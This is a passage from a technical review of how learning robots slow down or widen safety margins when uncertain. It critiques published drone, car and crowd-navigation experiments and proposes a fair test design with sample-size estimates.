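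The delivery robot may have no safe gain. If the networks all wrongly predict that a glass wall is open floor, n stays below 1 and the robot drives at 1.5 m/s whatever the gain. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe setting isn't guaranteed to exist and that finding one requires knowledge of the application. One solution is to apply the update to the robot's top speed instead, so that repeated close passes slow it down everywhere, even when its uncertainty score is low.

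In their navigation experiment, a robot could meet its target for average distance from people and still hit someone. They simulated a robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians recorded on video. The robot adjusted its penalty for being near people, aiming for an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. At the lowest learning rate, it averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. A robot that ignored people averaged 4.1 metres and also collided. At three higher learning rates, the adaptive robot had no collisions and reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds, while a permanently cautious robot never reached it. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single recorded scene in which the people couldn't react to the robot.

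The method is better suited to the simulated conveyor belt, where a robot picks up items and adjusts the belt's speed to keep failed grasps at 5%. Failures there are frequent, do little harm and are immediately visible. A robot near people should learn from close passes, because a rule that counts only collisions would raise the gain only after collisions had happened.

In later work, the guarantee is still a long-run one. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the update to groups of robots and again assumes that a sufficiently cautious setting is eventually safe. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a related method to decide when a safety filter should override a policy. Early tasks in effect calibrate the filter for later ones, so the guarantee describes the whole deployment better than any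 single task, and people who meet the robot on its first day benefit least.

### Caution in robots that are still learning

A robot that learns from its own driving needs data from unfamiliar situations to become less uncertain about them. If it avoids them, its uncertainty stays high and it keeps avoiding them. Kahn and colleagues warn that overly pessimistic uncertainty estimates would leave a robot "perpetually scared". In their simulations, higher gains slowed learning, and at the highest gains the drone never reached its best possible performance.

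Their real drone also ended training below its target speed when the gain was 2. They suggest that the estimates may have been too pessimistic, or that the planner may have settled on a mediocre strategy because the method doesn't search for better ones. Slow flights provide data, but the collision predictor takes the planned speed as an input, so networks trained mostly on slow flights may still give conflicting predictions for fast ones.

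*RCSP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation around moving obstacles, describes the same circularity in a planner that judges actions by their worst outcomes. The robot's beliefs determine its cautious choice, the choice determines which data it collects, and the data determine which beliefs it keeps. For example, a robot that believes a gap is dangerous and always detours around it never collects evidence that the gap is safe.

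Lütjens and colleagues try to prevent this by rewarding uncertain headings early on. They raise the weight on the variance linearly from −50,000 to 200. They tested this schedule with a fixed obstacle directly between the robot and its goal. When the obstacle was close to the start, 80% of runs with a constant penalty ended in a collision, because the untrained networks could not yet predict collisions reliably and the robot headed straight for its goal. With the rising penalty, the robot found a better policy after an average of five training sessions. When the obstacle was farther away, both versions learned to avoid nearly all collisions.

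The schedule strongly rewards uncertainty. If the weight increases throughout training, it is negative for 99.6% of that time. At the start, a heading whose predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 receives a bonus of 500 points, while the penalty for a certain collision is only 25. The bonus for that heading exceeds the collision penalty for about 95% of the schedule. The bonus shrinks once the networks' predictions for a heading converge, but this may happen only after the robot has crashed there several times.

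On a real robot, those crashes would require repairs, and the schedule would be unacceptable near people or stairs. A developer could complete the bold phase in simulation and start real training with a positive penalty, although networks that agree in simulation may still be wrong about a real building. The developer could also reward uncertain directions but cap the speed. A crash at 0.3 m/s has 4% of the energy of one at 1.5 m/s, and a padded robot can probably withstand it in an empty test area.

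People can also supply some of the missing experience. Kahn and colleagues started training their real drone with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, a pilot took over when a crash was imminent. The algorithm recorded the intervention as a collision, so the drone could learn from the mistake without the full impact.

### When slowing down raises the uncertainty

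The feedback loop in which an arm's smaller steps raise its uncertainty could also affect a driving robot whose training data contain little slow driving. This is a hypothesis, because Hu and colleagues tested only half of the loop. When they slowed a simulated arm to 0.3 times its normal speed, its observations were typically 1.68 times as far from the nearest training examples. The ratio was 1.73 when they measured only the current observation, so the increase probably isn't explained by closer spacing between the eight successive observations the policy receives at once. They didn't make the arm's speed depend on this distance, so they couldn't see whether each slowdown would cause another.

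Suppose n rises by c for each m/s that the delivery robot slows down. In the glass corridor, n is 2 at full speed, and with k = 0.4 the robot should drive at 0.9 m/s if slowing down doesn't change n. If c is 0.5, the robot settles at 0.64 m/s. If c is 1, it drops to the minimum of 0.3 m/s.

With a larger c, the robot can get stuck at low speed. Suppose c is 2.5 and the robot returns to an ordinary corridor, where n would be 0.5 at full speed. At 0.3 m/s, n is 0.5 + 2.5 × 1.2 = 3.5, so the response keeps the robot at 0.3 m/s even though its surroundings are familiar.

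To test for this, a developer can disconnect the score from the speed and drive the same familiar corridor at 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3 m/s. If n is higher at the same places on the slower drives, the difference gives c. The developer can then reconnect them, raise the score artificially for a few seconds and check that the robot returns to full speed afterwards.

If it doesn't, the best remedy is probably to add slow driving to the training data. Networks that take several images at once could also receive images spaced by distance travelled instead of time, so that slow and fast drives look alike. Normalising the score separately for each speed would break the loop too, but if the collision predictions are less accurate at 0.3 m/s, the higher score is correct and normalising would hide the problem. The developer should therefore compare prediction errors at each speed first.

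## What the experiments show about preventing failures

A robot that slows down when it is uncertain may crash less often, crash just as often but more gently, or only take longer to crash. Kahn and colleagues tried to distinguish between these outcomes in experiments with a simulated drone, a real drone and a model car. Later experiments added people and crowds, mostly in simulation.

### A simulated drone that learned from its crashes

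The simulated drone had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s past a cylinder 40 centimetres across, using camera images of 16 by 16 pixels. Kahn and colleagues ran 20 rounds of 20 flights and retrained the networks on all the data after each round. They repeated this with five random seeds, for a total of 2,000 flights per setting.

With a caution gain (λ_STD) of zero, the drone ended up close to its target speed but crashed at high speed along the way. Higher gains led to fewer and slower crashes.

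The drone might have done equally well by being careful everywhere. To test this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the networks' disagreement with a constant:

pessimistic probability = sigmoid(mean logit + constant)

Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone worse at its task without making it safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer but much worse at its task. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty estimate contains real information about the drone's surroundings and doesn't just slow the drone down everywhere.

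The results support this, but the baseline was weak. A large constant also hides the difference between a clear path with a mean logit of, say, −5 and a blocked path with a mean logit of 1.

| Constant | Pessimistic probability, clear path | Pessimistic probability, blocked path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

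With a constant of 10, both paths look like near-certain crashes, so the drone has little reason to steer around the cylinder. The real logits may have been further from zero, but a constant of 100 makes any path with a logit above −95 look like a near-certain crash. A drone with a low speed limit that still steered by its predictions would have been a stronger baseline. Kahn and colleagues report no constants between 10, which didn't help, and 100, which was too high, so a useful level of constant caution may lie between them.

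When the drone ignored uncertainty, raising the collision weight λ_COLL to penalize collisions more heavily did not reduce the number of crashes either. This is probably because the weight multiplies the predicted collision probability, which is close to zero when the networks wrongly predict a clear path.

Suppose the networks' average prediction is a 0.1% chance of collision. Under the simplified speed formula, v* / (1 + λ_COLL × P), raising λ_COLL from 10 to 100 slows the drone only from 0.495 to 0.455 m/s. If the networks' logits have a standard deviation of 3, a caution gain of 2 raises P to 29%, which slows the drone to 0.13 m/s even with λ_COLL at 10.

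### The real drone and the model car

The real drone had to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 m/s. Kahn and colleagues ran five complete experiments with a gain of 2 and five with a gain of zero. The cautious drone had far fewer crashes, especially fast ones, but took longer to approach its target speed and was still below it at the end.

In the flights shown from one experiment, the drone flew slowly in the first round and didn't crash. It flew faster in the second round and hit the obstacle, and in the third it passed the obstacle at high speed. The crash suggests that the drone's caution can ease before its predictions are good enough.

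The crash counts for the real drone also depend on a pilot's judgement, because each takeover to prevent a crash was counted as a crash. The pilot has less time to wait before intervening when the drone flies fast. Some takeovers may have interrupted flights that would have cleared the obstacle, which would inflate the count for the faster drone.

The model car had to drive at 1.2 m/s in any direction without hitting an obstacle or the side walls. Kahn and colleagues ran two experiments with a gain of 1 and two with a gain of zero. The cautious car, with a gain of 1, had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s and reached similar speeds.

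That difference could easily be due to chance. If the car had 100 such crashes when it didn't account for uncertainty, it had 87 when it did, and two counts of this size differ by 13 or more about a third of the time even when the true rates are equal. The crashes within one experiment also aren't independent, since they come from the same series of networks.

The 13% figure also doesn't show whether caution prevented crashes or only softened them. If 13 fast crashes had become slow ones, the count of crashes above 0.6 m/s would have fallen by the same amount.

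### Crashes in training and crashes in use

All of these crash counts come from training. They measure how much damage a robot does while it learns, which matters if each crash breaks a propeller, but not how safe the robot is afterwards.

There is no sign that caution made the trained car safer, though it may have made the car's learning gentler. By the end of training, the car avoided collisions in almost 70% of its drives, whether or not it took uncertainty into account.

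This isn't strong evidence against graded caution in use, because the car was driving on the track where it had trained. The networks had trained on many similar images, so their predictions may have agreed, in which case the rule would have slowed the car very little. Testing graded caution in use requires putting the trained robot somewhere unfamiliar.

Uncertainty-scaled caution also has an advantage during training that has little to do with recognising dangerous places. The networks' predictions differ about almost everything at first and converge as data accumulate, so the robot starts slowly and speeds up over time. A speed limit that rises on a fixed timetable would have a similar effect. The constant baseline lacks this advantage because its level of caution stays the same in every round.

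Stachowicz and Levine's simulated off-road car achieved most of its reduction in rollovers without using epistemic uncertainty, partly through a speed limit that rose during training. Part of the benefit in Kahn and colleagues' results may likewise come from starting slowly rather than from knowing where to be careful.

### Trained robots in unfamiliar conditions

Lütjens and colleagues tested trained policies in conditions missing from training. They began with a simple network trained only on obstacles to the robot's right. When an obstacle appeared on the left, the network wrongly predicted that some headings towards it were safe, but those predictions were also highly uncertain. A planner that penalises uncertainty would therefore avoid those headings.

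The main experiment used a simulated robot and one moving obstacle, which helped avoid collisions during training. For the tests, the researchers corrupted the robot's observations in four ways. They compared the robot with a version with no variance penalty.

| Change to the observations | Average uncertainty | Compared with training | Effect of the penalty on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.363 | 1× | About the same |
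| Noise in position and velocity | 0.820 | 2.3× | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 3.8× | Fewer |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | 5.3× | About the same |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 6.6× | Fewer |

The penalty prevented collisions in three of the four unfamiliar conditions, which is better evidence of prevention than the car's results. The robot could only change its heading, so slowing down can't explain the difference.

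A larger rise in uncertainty did not mean that the penalty helped more. Noise raised the uncertainty slightly more than twofold, and the penalty helped. Dropped observations raised it more than fivefold, but the penalty prevented no collisions, although the robot reached its goal sooner with it. An uncertainty score can correctly detect a problem that the robot's available response doesn't address.

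The comparison is also flawed because the two robots learned from different experience. The cautious robot's penalty started at a large negative value, so it explored uncertain headings early in training, whereas the baseline's penalty was zero throughout. The cautious robot may have had fewer collisions partly because its training data were more varied, rather than because it avoided uncertainty during the test. The two did about equally well in familiar conditions, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Lütjens and colleagues could have separated the two effects by setting the trained cautious robot's penalty to zero for the test.

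The uncertainty estimate did not rise significantly when the obstacle stopped cooperating, which seems to be the change most relevant to real use. Lütjens and colleagues note that cooperative pedestrians, like uncooperative ones, walk in a straight line while far from the robot. An uncooperative pedestrian may therefore look familiar until she fails to move aside, when the robot has less time to respond.

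### Switching to a conservative planner around people

In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues had their simulated robot switch to ORCA when it was uncertain. ORCA is a conventional method that excludes velocities predicted to cause a collision. For extra caution, the robot then treated people as 1.5 times their actual size. The team considered having the robot slow down instead, but decided against it because slowing isn't always safe when people move fast.

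The robot switches when its uncertainty is above a threshold and a person is close and getting closer. The results therefore don't show whether a graded response would be enough.

The learned policy had been trained with one person. Flögel and colleagues then made the test conditions harder in four ways and measured how many of its collisions the switch prevented.

| Change from training | Prevented using dropout | Prevented using an ensemble |
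|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 100% | 79% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| Noisy actions | 6% | 0% |

The last row shows that even a conservative command can go wrong if the robot doesn't move as commanded. Dropout did better than the ensemble in every row, although Kahn and colleagues warn that dropout underestimates uncertainty. A developer should therefore compare the two methods on their own robot instead of assuming that the ensemble is better.

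Two features of the test probably make the switch look better than it would in practice. First, Flögel and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after studying how uncertainty responded to these kinds of change, but a robot in use will also meet changes nobody has studied. Second, the simulated people moved according to the ORCA model, so the backup controller's assumptions about them were unusually accurate.

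The comparison also lacks a constant-caution baseline. A robot that switched to ORCA whenever someone came close, regardless of its uncertainty, might have prevented as many collisions, so it isn't clear how much the uncertainty estimate contributed beyond the distance check.

### Uncertainty-scaled margins in crowds

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to cross a 12 by 12 metre area containing 20 people. The robot predicts where each person will walk and uses its recent prediction errors to estimate the likely error, an approach similar to Dixit and colleagues' adaptive margins. Zones around people's predicted positions grow with the estimated errors, and a constraint during training limits how far the robot intrudes into them.

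The table compares three versions of the policy. One doesn't receive the error estimates, one receives them as an extra input, and one also has the constraint. Each entry gives the collision rate and the average time to reach the goal.

| Test crowd | No error estimates | Estimates as input | Estimates and constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3%, 12.9 s | 5.9%, 13.4 s | 2.9%, 17.5 s |
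| A fifth of people can move at up to 2 m/s | 25.8%, 13.3 s | 23.0%, 14.1 s | 12.8%, 18.3 s |
| Different model of walking | 4.3%, 12.4 s | 2.6%, 13.1 s | 1.0%, 18.2 s |
| People in tight groups | 28.9%, 14.9 s | 16.9%, 15.7 s | 5.7%, 20.2 s |

(For the groups, Yao and colleagues' text and table disagree about which of the first two versions did worse.)

Giving the policy the error estimates helped only a little in the first three crowds. Compared with the estimates alone, adding the constraint cut the collision rate by 45% to 66%, depending on the crowd, but the robot took 29% to 39% longer to finish its journey. With the constraint, the robot's path in the familiar crowd was 25% longer than without any estimates, and its journey took 36% more time. Most of the extra time came from detours, since its average speed fell by only about 8%.

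This is good evidence that the whole system prevents collisions, even in some unfamiliar crowds. It is weaker evidence for scaling the zones to uncertainty, because the comparison doesn't include a policy with the same constraint but fixed-size zones. Yao and colleagues also drove a real robot through sparse and dense crowds outdoors. They leave larger real-world trials, and a comparison of how often people have to intervene, to future work.

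A more recent experiment does include fixed margins. *DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) gives a learned policy a map that marks where people may be over the next 4 seconds. In the full version, the marked area around each predicted position grows with the prediction's uncertainty. In another version, the area is always the largest size the full version allows. Each version completed the same 90 tasks in a simulated hospital setting not used in training.

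| What the map shows | Collisions | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Current positions only | 41.1% | 0.149 m/s |
| Predicted positions, no margin | 47.8% | 0.136 m/s |
| Predicted positions, fixed margin | 45.6% | 0.157 m/s |
| Predicted positions, scaled margin | 25.6% | 0.117 m/s |

The scaled margin led to 23 collisions and the fixed one to 41. A gap this large is unlikely to come from chance differences between runs, though another round of training might change it. (A collision here means coming within about 10 centimetres of something, so some were near-misses.)

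The result favours scaled margins over one large fixed margin, but the scaling is only partly a response to unreliable tracking. The margin also grows with the prediction time according to a fixed formula that allows for people speeding up or slowing down. Even with perfect tracking, that part of the standard deviation is

0.25 × t² metres

along the person's direction of travel, where t is the number of seconds ahead. It reaches the maximum of 0.8 metres at about 1.8 seconds. From then on, the margin in that direction is the same for a well-tracked person and a badly tracked one. A margin that grew with time in the same way for everyone might have achieved much of the improvement, and Feng and colleagues didn't test one.

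The system also ran on a small real robot in eight unfamiliar corridors, offices and reception areas, with 24 runs per method. The robot collided in seven runs when its map showed only current positions and in five with scaled margins, a difference too small to be strong evidence that scaled margins prevent collisions. This test did not include the fixed margin.

Adding a switching response seemed to help more. A second network estimates the risk that the policy will cause a collision within about 4 seconds and hands control to a recovery policy when the risk is high. With the switch, collisions fell from 25.6% to 13.3% in simulation and from five runs to one on the real robot. The real-robot difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five if both versions were equally safe. However, three of the 24 real runs with the switch exceeded the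 time limit, compared with none without it.

Ren and colleagues report improvements on real robots too, but their method uses uncertainty to blend several candidate movements and also changes how the policy generates them. Their results therefore don't test the effect of slowing down or keeping more distance.

### Whether the benefit comes only from going slower

A slower robot usually has a shorter stopping distance, so it can avoid some crashes even if its uncertainty score is useless. Feng and colleagues' robot was 25% slower with scaled margins than with fixed ones, which might explain part of the difference in their results.

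Speed alone can't explain the collision rates, because methods with similar average speeds had very different rates in the same test. A robot controlled by ORCA averaged 0.125 m/s and collided in 65.6% of runs. One with a conventional planner averaged 0.114 m/s and collided in 3.3%, but it ran out of time in 61.1%. But these averages cover only successful runs, so they don't show how fast the robots were moving when they collided.

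Limiting the length of each run in seconds can also favour slow robots. Each of the model car's drives ended at a crash or after 5 seconds. In that time, the car covers 6 metres at 1.2 m/s but only 3 metres at 0.6 m/s. If it crashed once per 20 metres on average at either speed, it would crash in 26% of the fast drives and 14% of the slow ones. The slow car would be no better at avoiding obstacles, but more of its drives would end before it reached the point where it would have crashed.

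Yao and colleagues' results don't have this problem. Their cautious robot spent more time in the crowd and travelled farther, which would have given it more chances to collide, so its lower collision rate is more convincing. Dividing the collision rate in the familiar crowd by the average path length gives about 3.8 collisions per kilometre without the error estimates and 1.2 with the estimates and the constraint.

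### What a fair test would look like

To find out whether uncertainty-scaled caution prevents crashes, a developer needs to compare several versions of the same trained policy. Retraining each version would mix the effect of caution with that of different training data, as in Lütjens and colleagues' comparison.

The first version has its normal caution gain and the second has a gain of zero. The third is a baseline with constant caution and the same average speed as the first. To match the speeds, the developer drives the first version over all the test routes, divides the total distance by the total time, and adjusts the third version's speed limit until its average speed is the same. The third version must still steer by its collision predictions, unlike Kahn and colleagues' drone with a constant of 100.

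Matching the speed separately in each building makes the test harder, because the baseline then also drives more slowly in unfamiliar buildings. If the scaled version still does better, its uncertainty score must be higher in dangerous places within a building, not just higher in new buildings.

A fourth version uses a shuffled uncertainty signal. It slows down as often and as sharply as the first, but at the wrong moments. If it crashes no more often than the first, the timing of the caution doesn't matter and the uncertainty score isn't useful.

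The developer should shuffle the signal in blocks of several seconds, or replay the signal from another run. Shuffling the scores image by image would scatter the high ones, and smoothing would then remove most of them. For example, suppose 10% of images have high scores and the robot uses the median of the last three. If the high scores occur at random, the median is high only 2.8% of the time, so the robot would hardly slow down. If the planner uses a separate score for each heading, the shuffled signal should take the whole set of scores from another moment.

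The developer also has to choose the unfamiliar test conditions before seeing any results, and keep them separate from the conditions used to set the thresholds. The test conditions should include harmless changes that look strange, such as a new carpet, and dangerous ones that look ordinary, such as glass walls and people who don't make way. A test with only noisy images would favour a score that detects noise.

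Each run should continue until the robot reaches its goal, crashes or gets stuck, with a time limit long enough for the slowest version to finish. Getting stuck should count as a separate kind of failure, since a robot that never moves doesn't crash.

Crashes per metre are a better measure than crashes per run or per hour. *CARE* (2025), which adds collision avoidance to existing camera-based navigation policies, uses a related measure, the average distance travelled before the first collision. Its test robots explored until they crashed or had travelled 30 metres, with 20 trials for each robot and method. The average distance is easy to understand, but the cap hides differences between robots that rarely crash. If one robot averages a crash every 100 metres and another every 200, 74% and 86% of their trials would reach the cap. Dividing the number of crashes by the total distance avoids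 this problem.

The developer should also sort the crashes by impact speed. The invented results below show why, with all numbers per kilometre.

| Version | Crashes below 0.5 m/s | Crashes above 0.5 m/s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Constant caution at the same average speed | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Scaled caution, if it prevents crashes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Scaled caution, if it only softens them | 7 | 2 | 9 |

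The last two rows have the same number of fast crashes, so a developer who counted only those couldn't tell them apart. The difference matters most where even a slow failure is serious, such as near a stairwell.

Combined scores and success rates can also leave it unclear whether a method reduced crashes. On the simulated nano-drone task, Wu and colleagues' method had the best average score in dense clutter, but that score depends on reaching the target as well as on avoiding obstacles, so it doesn't show whether the drone crashed less. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review, credits Liu and colleagues' adaptive drone with higher success rates than fixed policies, but a drone can also succeed more often by running out of time less often.

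### How many runs the test needs

Suppose one version fails in 10% of runs and another in 5%. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed to tell them apart:

runs per version ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For 10% and 5%, the formula gives

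7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430 runs per version

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |

Testing all four versions would take about 1,720 runs, or 86 hours at 3 minutes per run, including the time to reset the robot. Feng and colleagues' real-robot test used only 24 runs per version. With that many runs, the version that fails 5% of the time would have fewer failures than the other in 65% of experiments, the same number in 18%, and more in 17%.

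Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. The developer starts two versions from the same position in the same scene and counts the pairs in which exactly one fails. In the best case, the safer version never fails where the other succeeds, and about 160 pairs are enough. Tests with people will need more pairs, because people don't behave the same way twice.

When a method affects training, the number of trained policies is the main limit on comparing versions, because simulated runs are easy to add. Yao and colleagues tested each policy in 1,250 simulated runs but trained each version only three times. When the robot moved among people in groups, the collision rate of the version without error estimates had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points between trainings. If two versions both vary that much, the difference between their three-training averages has a standard error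 of about 5 points, as large as the gap between collision rates of 10% and 5%. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 25 trainings per version, however many runs each policy completes.
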